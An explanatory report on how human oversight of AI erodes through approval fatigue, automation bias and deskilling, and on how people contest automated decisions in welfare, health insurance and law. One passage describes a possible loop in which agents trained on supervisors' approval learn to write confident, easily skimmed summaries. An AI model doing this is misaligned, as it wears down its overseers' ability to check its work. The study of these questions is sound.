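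Feedback may help more. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice could explain some of the increase. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so they didn't get much better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

### Do agents weaken their own oversight?

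Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. They start from the fact that nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to supervise it while it works. That person receives plans, tool calls and requests for approval faster than she can properly review them. Since most requests are harmless, she soon develops approval fatigue. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she loses track of what the agent is doing and gradually loses some of the skill needed to judge it. As the agent improves, she becomes less prepared for the rare case in which she has to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation.

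Developers often train and evaluate AI agents on human approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make supervisors even less likely to read closely.

Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Decades of experiments support the claim that people monitor reliable automation poorly. For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Several developers have also described losing focus while reviewing agents' work. But these observations do not show that the same people supervised agents better a year earlier. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing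 essays with a language model, but it did not test whether they could oversee an agent. The feedback loop is an inference from how developers train models, and Mitchell and colleagues call it potential.

People may adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues counter that an agent asks the user to authorise actions as part of a longer plan, which is much harder to follow than a document returned by a search engine. The programmers who improved after seeing their results are some evidence that people can adapt, although they were working on short tasks with clear right answers.

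Weaker oversight also does not necessarily lead to more harm. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10 percent of tasks and its supervisor catches 60 percent of them. Four percent of tasks then go wrong. If a better agent makes mistakes in only 2 percent of tasks and its complacent supervisor catches one in ten, 1.8 percent go wrong. Complacency matters most when the remaining mistakes are more serious than the ones the better agent avoids, or when conditions change and the error rate rises again. If it rose to 10 percent and the supervisor still caught only one mistake in ten, 9 percent of tasks would go wrong, more than twice as many as with the original agent.

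### Adding friction on purpose

*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps that make people think about a case before they accept a system's answer. For example, users may have to record their own view first, wait for the recommendation, or request it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared three such designs with two ordinary ways of explaining an AI's advice. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

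Later work gives the idea some support. De Jong and colleagues (2025) report less overreliance when a system gives only part of its explanation and the user must complete the reasoning. Full explanations are less promising. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. Such experiments are usually short, and even if a forcing step works in the first hour, users could be clicking through it without thinking by the third month.

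Friction also takes time. If recording their own view first adds two minutes to each of the benefits office's 1,520 flagged claims, caseworkers will need 51 hours a month on top of the current 253. The office could reduce this by requiring the step only for drafts that would stop someone's payments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval and letting supervisors review related actions together, so that supervisors get fewer requests and each one deserves attention. The extra step also has to require the right thing. Most of the programmers who missed silent defects had done additional checks, so a box labelled "Have you checked this?" would have changed little. Asking them to name a requirement that no test had covered might have helped more.

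Warnings can also direct attention to the cases that need it without slowing down the others. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks, together with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. It can catch an error that one model makes and the others detect, but an error that all the models share would get a green light, which might make doctors check even less.

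### When deferring is right

Most of these experiments count following wrong advice as a failure, but people also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Many doctors would evidently have done better by deferring more. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, AI assistance improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

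*Appropriate reliance* means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this perfectly, because a user who always knew when the advice was wrong would not need it. A more practical standard is for the user to follow the system when, given what she can know at the time, it is more likely to be right than she is.

When decisions are yes-or-no, a reviewer meets this standard only if more than half of her overrides are correct. Suppose the benefits office's model gets 95 of 100 decisions right, while a caseworker on her own would get 85. She overrides the model ten times. Four of these overrides correct errors, but the other six replace a right decision with a wrong one. That leaves 93 correct decisions, two fewer than if she had approved everything.

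An officer could reasonably conclude that she should defer to the model on most claims and override it only when she has specific evidence, such as a payslip that contradicts its draft decision. But which of them is more accurate can change. If new filing rules cut the model to 80 correct decisions in 100 and she still gets 85, she would do better to trust her own judgement. After a year of deferring, she would have made few independent decisions from which she could learn this.

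## Whether people keep the skill to take over

Deferring to the model for a year may also make the caseworker worse at deciding alone. If lack of practice reduces her accuracy from 85 correct decisions in 100 to 78, and new filing rules reduce the model's to 80, she can no longer improve on its decisions, and the office may have nobody left who can.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they try to do without her. Bainbridge's first irony is that the designers' own mistakes can be a major cause of trouble once the plant is running. The second is that the operator still has to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an odd assortment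 of tasks with little support.

One of those tasks is to take over when the automation fails. According to Bainbridge, the operator then needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Operators develop this skill by running the process, and automation takes that practice away. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator has to intervene, so she may need to be at her most skilled.

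### Losing skill, never learning it, and losing track

A caseworker with twenty years' experience may lose some of her skill because an AI model now drafts her decisions. A colleague who joined after the office bought the model may never have learned to decide a claim from scratch. Even a caseworker with all the necessary skill could fail because she does not know the current state of the case. If the model goes down halfway through, she has to find out which documents it has already checked and what it found in them.

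These problems need different remedies. Refresher practice may be enough for the experienced caseworker, but her colleague needs full training, which takes longer. Both will also need good records to see what has happened in a half-finished case, and some time for the handover, because people cannot switch instantly from monitoring a task to doing it.

A poor result on an unaided test does not show which of these problems a person has, or whether she has simply stopped paying attention because she expects the machine to help. Most of the evidence on lost skill has this weakness.

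### A model of skill and practice

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats skill as a stock that an organisation has to keep replenishing. In its model, staff and an automated checker both look for errors in the same work. The staff's skill decays over time, and practice and training restore it, but at a cost and after a delay. While the checker works, skilled staff catch some of the errors it would miss. A better checker misses fewer errors, so an extra hour of practice prevents less harm, and an organisation that weighs costs against benefits will pay for less practice. Its staff then have less skill when the checker fails. The managers in the model foresee this loss of skill and accept it, so the result does not depend on anyone being complacent.

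In symbols, let *K* be the staff's skill. A share *q* of it survives from one period to the next, and the practice and training of this period add *u*, which only counts from the next period:

*K* next period = *q* × *K* now + *u*

Detection depends on how clearly the available evidence separates faulty work from sound work. Gan and Gan add up the evidence from three sources: 0.25 for what people without special training can see, *K* for the staff's skill, and *G* for the checker. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

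*detection* = Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. When the checker fails, *G* drops to zero.

The formula shows that a better checker makes skill less valuable. For staff with no special skill, gaining one unit of it raises detection from 13 to 30 percent without a checker, from 47 to 59 percent with a weak one (*G* = 2.25), and from 99.1 to only 99.4 percent with a strong one (*G* = 16). With a strong checker, there is therefore little reason to pay for the training.

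Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training an organisation would choose if it bore the full harm from undetected errors. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
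| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker is the least prepared for the checker to fail, though it catches up quickly because it starts retraining at once. During interruptions it misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. Averaged over interruptions and normal periods, it misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent. Whether the lower average justifies the higher rate during interruptions depends on how much harm an error does during an interruption and whether the organisation can postpone its decisions until the checker is back.

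An organisation that bears only part of the harm from errors has even less reason to keep its staff in practice. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it. A benefits office may well be in this position, since claimants bear much of the harm from its wrong decisions.

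These figures come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. In the simulation, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time and a typical interruption lasts about eight periods, which would be very poor reliability for a hosted model. Gan and Gan also assume that staff and checker provide independent evidence, that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, and that 15 percent of skill is lost in each period without practice. If the tool made expert judgement more useful instead of replacing it, improving the tool could give the organisation more reason to train its staff.

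The simulation also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, so retraining starts immediately. In the benefits office, the model could go on producing confidently worded drafts for months after the filing rules changed, and nobody would have begun to retrain.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation can't rely on retraining its staff after a failure, because it has to make decisions before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much extra skill the organisation needs at the start. Suppose it must have a skill level of 1 to meet its detection target without the checker. Also suppose that staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and that new training first helps four periods after the failure.

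If the staff start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. For a target of detecting half of all errors, the formula above implies that they would detect only 41 percent by the fourth round of decisions. To stay on target, they must start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372. They then fall to 1.235 and 1.111 and reach 1 just before the new training takes effect. In general, with a delay of *L* periods,

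*skill needed at the start* = *skill the target requires* / *q*^(*L* − 1)

The starting level staff need rises quickly the longer training takes to help. If it took eight periods, they would have to start at about 2.09, more than double what the target requires.

This calculation assumes that no training is already under way, that the interruption lasts until the new training takes effect, and that working without the checker does not maintain skill. The last assumption seems pessimistic for a benefits office, where caseworkers would get a lot of practice from deciding every claim by hand. An organisation can also manage with less skill if it accepts more false alarms. In the simulation, letting reviewers reject 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent raises detection with the worst-prepared staff from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. In the benefits office, this change would wrongly flag four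 times as many honest claims.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Two studies of colonoscopy tested whether doctors who have worked with AI get worse at finding bowel growths without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

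Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

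In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure needs no laboratory analysis but depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size.

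| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrospective, before and after AI arrived | Prospective, before, during and after AI use |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies compared | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Doctors' use of AI during the second unaided period | Continuing on other days | Finished |
| What doctors had to find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
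| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Unaided detection afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found growths less often afterwards. Both figures allow for differences between doctors, and the Polish figure also allows for patients' age and sex.

The fall of 6 percentage points in the Polish study is unlikely to be chance, since its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5, but it may have causes other than AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Their caseload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. With the AI tool on, doctors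 found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower share than before the centres introduced it, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials have found that such tools raise detection, so the patients had probably changed, unless the doctors had also become worse at working with the tool.

The fall also seems too fast to mean that doctors with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI's help. If so, they still had the skill but were not fully using it, and their performance might recover quickly once they stopped expecting help. For patients with missed adenomas, the cause makes no difference. The study found no sign of a fall in the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but it was too small to rule one out.

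The Norwegian study rules out a large lasting loss but not a small one. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting detection rate of 28.3 percent, that means a change of between a fall of about 5 points and a rise of about 2. A lasting fall of 6 points, the size of the fall in Poland, is just outside that range, but one of 3 or 4 points would fit the data. For the less experienced doctors, the range runs from a fall of roughly 5 points to a rise of roughly 7.

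The less experienced doctors' rate practically didn't change once the analysis accounts for who did each colonoscopy (odds ratio 1.03). Their unadjusted rate rose from 31.9 percent before AI to 36.3 percent after it, but three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. All three had started with below-average rates, so doing so few raised the group's average.

Both results could be correct. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and a dip in the first few weeks might not show in an average over the whole last phase. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it much.

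Omer Ahmad of University College London called the Polish study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a comment that Healthcare in Europe quotes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the study, argues that doctors may be shifting their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter considers this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, which is a fair description given the changes in caseload.

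### Learning with AI help

People who learn a task with AI help may never acquire the skill to do it alone. In a 2026 experiment, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn a new programming library and gave a randomly chosen group AI help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that this group scored 17 percent lower than the others on a later test without AI, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). The group with AI help also did not finish the task significantly faster.

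How developers used the AI seems to have mattered. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those who stayed engaged with the problem kept more of what they learned than those who delegated it. But the developers chose how to use the AI, and those who were already struggling may have delegated more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. They also chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

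*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes other experiments, with mixed results. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved performance at first but lowered it afterwards, mainly among people who had requested solutions instead of hints. But when Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

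AI may even help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with an AI tool and three who had trained without one. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. Each group had 3,000 patients, so the difference is statistically clear. But with only three doctors per group and no random assignment, those who trained with AI may simply have been better or more careful doctors.

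These trainees may have done well, while the programmers did not, because they got a different kind of help. A colonoscopy tool marks a spot on the screen, but the trainee still has to guide the camera, look at the spot and decide what it is. Each mark can teach her what to look for. A coding assistant can write the whole solution, and the programmer can hand it in without understanding it. New caseworkers who receive finished drafts from the model are in a situation more like the programmers'.

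### Airline pilots

Aviation has used automation for much longer than offices have. Gan and Gan summarise three simulator studies. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' performance in manual flight was related to how much they had recently flown. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school.

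Long experience therefore does not seem to make up for a lack of recent practice, at least for precise manual control. These are correlations, however, and pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. Regulators were concerned enough to encourage manual flying and require some recent practice. But in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the aviation regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

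### Which skills fade, and how quickly

Cognitive skills appear more vulnerable than physical ones. Besides the study by Casner and colleagues, Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. This is a problem for overseeing AI in offices, where almost all the work is cognitive. A caseworker, for example, has to notice that a payslip contradicts a draft and know which rule applies.

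AI can affect people's skills over very different timescales. Learners can miss out on a skill in a single session if AI does the work for them, though researchers have rarely followed them long enough to see whether they catch up. Experienced professionals may perform worse unaided within three months, but the only direct evidence for this is the Polish study, and the drop may reflect attention more than ability. Okumura and colleagues, as described by Pedersen and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use in colonoscopy. But doctors normally improve with experience, so three more years of it could have offset some loss of skill.

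Nobody has yet followed people who review AI decisions, such as caseworkers or programmers, for several years and regularly tested them without the AI. Nobody knows how long they would need to regain a lost skill either, although the reserve calculation depends on this. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and testing throughout how well everyone detects errors without it. This would separate the tool's effect from other changes over time.

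Such a study would have to be large. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures skill with a standard error of about 0.8 on their scale, while staff in their intermediate example would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice. A caseworker could therefore lose skill for several periods before a test of 200 old claims clearly showed it. The office would detect the loss sooner if it combined the results of many caseworkers, but it would then learn little about which of them could still take over.

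## How affected people challenge decisions

If caseworkers approve the model's drafts without reading them, or no longer know how to judge them, the claimant may be the only person who can tell that a decision is wrong, because she knows details such as what she earned last March. To get the decision changed, she has to convince someone at the office, usually while living without the money.

### What a claimant needs

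Someone whose payments have been stopped first needs to know that an AI system contributed to the decision. If the letter mentions only that the payments have stopped, they may assume they filled in a form wrongly. They also need reasons specific enough to dispute. "Your income does not match our records" gives them little to check, but the name of an employer and a month would let them look for the right payslip.

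The institution that made a decision will hold some of the evidence a person needs to challenge it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that Idaho had denied them any meaningful chance to contest the cuts to their budgets, which they could show without knowing how the formula worked. They won a settlement in 2017 that required Idaho to replace the formula, but the state had not fully introduced the replacement by 2026, more than fourteen years after the dispute began.

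The person who hears the appeal must have the authority to override the system's output and be willing to do so. The claimant also needs enough time to meet the deadline and enough money to live on until the appeal is decided.

Someone whose payments were stopped after a model flagged her may not recover everything she lost, even if she successfully challenges the decision. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correcting a harm from compensating for it and from preventing it. Restoring her payments corrects the decision, but it doesn't compensate her for the late fees on her rent or prevent the model from flagging her again next month.

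### Cheap decisions, expensive appeals

Suppose that caseworkers in the benefits office now approve almost every draft unread, so a flag is enough to stop someone's payments until she appeals. Since the filing rules changed, the model has flagged 720 honest people a month. If 10 percent of them appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the number of errors corrected is

720 × 0.10 × 0.80 ≈ 58

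The other 662 people still don't get their money. The appeals process corrects only 8 percent of the errors, even though four out of five people who appeal win. If every appeal succeeded, it would still correct only 72 errors. If half of the 720 people appealed and the success rate stayed the same, it would correct 288.

Another decision by the model takes almost no staff time, but an appeal takes up the time of both the claimant and a caseworker. If each appeal takes the office three hours, 72 appeals take 216 hours a month. If all 720 people appealed, the office would need 2,160 hours, more than the nearly 1,700 it would take to review all 10,000 claims by hand. The model would stop saving staff time at about 556 appeals. Part of the office's savings therefore depends on people giving up, even if nobody there wants them to.

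The office could also learn from appeals that conditions have changed. Before the new filing rules, the model flagged 450 honest people a month, which at the same rates meant 36 successful appeals. The rise from 36 to 58 is unlikely to be chance. But the success rate is 80 percent in both periods, so a manager who tracks only that rate will miss the change. She would learn more from the number of successful appeals and the reason for each, especially if most involve the same entry on the form.

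### Medicare Advantage

Appeals in American health insurance follow a similar pattern. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's own insurance for older and disabled people. The insurer must approve some treatments in advance, which is known as prior authorisation.

The latest full counts, for 2024, are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7 percent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9 percent.

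About 3.6 million denials were not appealed. The share of these that were wrong is probably lower than the four in five reversed on appeal, because people are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some successful appeals may also have supplied a document missing from the original request. But if even one in five of the unappealed denials was wrong, there would be about 730,000 wrong denials, nearly twice as many as were reversed on appeal.

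Figures for 2025 are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers six large Medicare Advantage insurers. On average, they denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that patients appealed. The new rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so the share of all denials corrected on appeal cannot be calculated from these figures. The figures also exclude smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the lower success rate may not mean that appeals became harder to win.

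Data on care after a hospital stay show that a success rate is not very informative on its own. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) gives its results for skilled nursing facilities, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises its results for two costlier kinds of care. The last column is the product of the two before it.

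| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Success rates ranged from 36 to 95 percent, but the share of denials reversed was similar for all three. An initial denial delayed care by an average of five or six days, which is a long time for someone waiting in hospital for rehabilitation after a stroke.

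The 95 percent figure also has more than one possible explanation. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the insurer's public quality rating. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to grant the ones it receives. The patient then gets her care, but no independent reviewer rules on whether the insurer should have denied it.

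Insurers use AI to review only some requests, and neither KFF nor HHS OIG separates denials that involved AI from those that staff made without it. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over an algorithmic tool that the company describes as only advisory. The figures are good evidence that few denials get corrected when most people don't appeal, but they don't show that AI made the denials less accurate.

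### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon

In three of the best-known public scandals over automated systems, people noticed the errors years before the institution admitted them.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Horizon, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Government legal advice, 2014 | Parents' complaints, 2014 | Subpostmasters' complaints, 2000 |
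| Finding that settled the matter | Federal Court, November 2019 | Parliamentary inquiry, December 2020 | High Court, December 2019 |
| Time between them | 5 years | 6 years | 19 years |

Robodebt was a scheme to recover welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so she appeared to owe money. She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

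Welfare recipients noticed the problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme as soon as the debt letters arrived. Government lawyers had already advised that averaging income was not a lawful basis for a debt, a Royal Commission found in 2023. Some recipients appealed successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, but it did not apply them to other recipients. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Later that year, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaging alone was not enough to prove a debt.

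The Dutch tax authority chose which childcare benefit applications to check using a risk model trained on earlier cases. Pi and colleagues note that the model treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. The model was only part of the problem. Officials stopped payments to about 300 families in 2014 because they suspected the families' childminding agency, not because of a score. The authority also demanded a whole year's benefits back over small mistakes, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice until October 2019.

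The families and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, were the first to notice the problem. The national ombudsman believed them in 2017, and that year a legal adviser inside the tax authority recommended compensation. The authority still did not pay, and the wider scandal came out only after journalists and members of parliament pursued it. The government resigned in January 2021, shortly after it promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

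Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran branches, responsible for shortfalls that Horizon showed. Subpostmasters noticed sums that made no sense and phoned the helpline, where staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. Courts generally accepted Horizon's figures, because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The subpostmasters could hardly provide such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known bugs. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data.

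In 2019, 555 subpostmasters won a group action in which the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. They settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them with about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

Robodebt and Horizon show what can happen when an institution trusts its computer and makes people prove the computer wrong. Neither system used machine learning. Robodebt divided an income figure by 26, and Horizon added up transactions, so they cannot show how often a learned model makes mistakes or how hard its mistakes are to explain. A welfare recipient could check Robodebt's calculation by hand, yet correction still took years. Someone disputing a learned model's score would have no such simple calculation to point to.

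### How institutions respond to challenges

Pi and colleagues compared 43 disputes over AI and other algorithmic systems. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit" and "petition", and added cases from earlier research and the news. From 87 candidates, they kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution. One researcher coded every case, two others each independently coded half, and all three discussed the 12 cases on which they disagreed. The disputes include individual appeals as well as protests against data centres and lawsuits over copyright.

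The institutions used six main tactics:

- They denied responsibility. The software company Workday argued that employers, and not its screening tools, made the hiring decisions.
- They denied or played down the harm. Arkansas pointed to people who had gained hours of home care under its algorithm, although nearly half of recipients had lost a substantial number.
- They disputed who could bring a challenge, or where.
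- They defended the algorithm as objective or efficient, or blamed the staff who used it.
- They kept information secret, as Idaho did with its formula.
- They made small concessions or delayed. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system.

The last tactic resembles what the Australian government did when it cancelled Masterton's debt.

Some disputes ended quickly. When Stanford University's algorithm for distributing COVID-19 vaccines gave very few early doses to junior hospital doctors, the university dropped it within the year. Ofqual's grading algorithm lasted only days after the results came out. In both cases, the harm was immediate, everyone knew who had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative, such as teachers' grades. Pi and colleagues found that strength in one respect did not make up for weakness in another. For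 example, data protection authorities in several EU countries fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no presence there.

The study can't show how often challenges succeed, because its cases come from public records and mostly involve disputes that attracted attention. Such a sample would miss the 662 people in the benefits office who never appealed. It would also miss an office that corrected a mistake after one phone call, so it may make institutions look more resistant than they usually are.

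### Rights in European law

European Union law gives people some of the things they need to contest a decision, though not all of these rights are usable yet.

| Provision | What it gives the person | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from decisions made solely by automated means | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | 2 December 2027 |
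| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably of little use before 2 December 2027 |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards, so a benefits claimant's rights depend partly on national legislation.

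The main limit is the word "solely", because the office can argue that a person made the decision if a caseworker signs off each draft. Regulators do not accept a token signature as human involvement, but the claimant may struggle to prove that nobody read her file. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning might help her if caseworkers almost never question a model's flag.

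Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output, as well as fully automated ones. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including decisions on public benefits. An affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 does not entitle them to a new decision, so they still need an appeals process under some other law to get one.

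The right in Article 86 takes effect on the Act's general application date, which remains 2 August 2026 according to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The right depends on this classification, so it probably has little practical effect until then, although a court could disagree.

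Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. If a system was on the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. On this wording, the benefits office might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 until then if its model stays the same, and a private bank with an old, unchanged system might never owe one.

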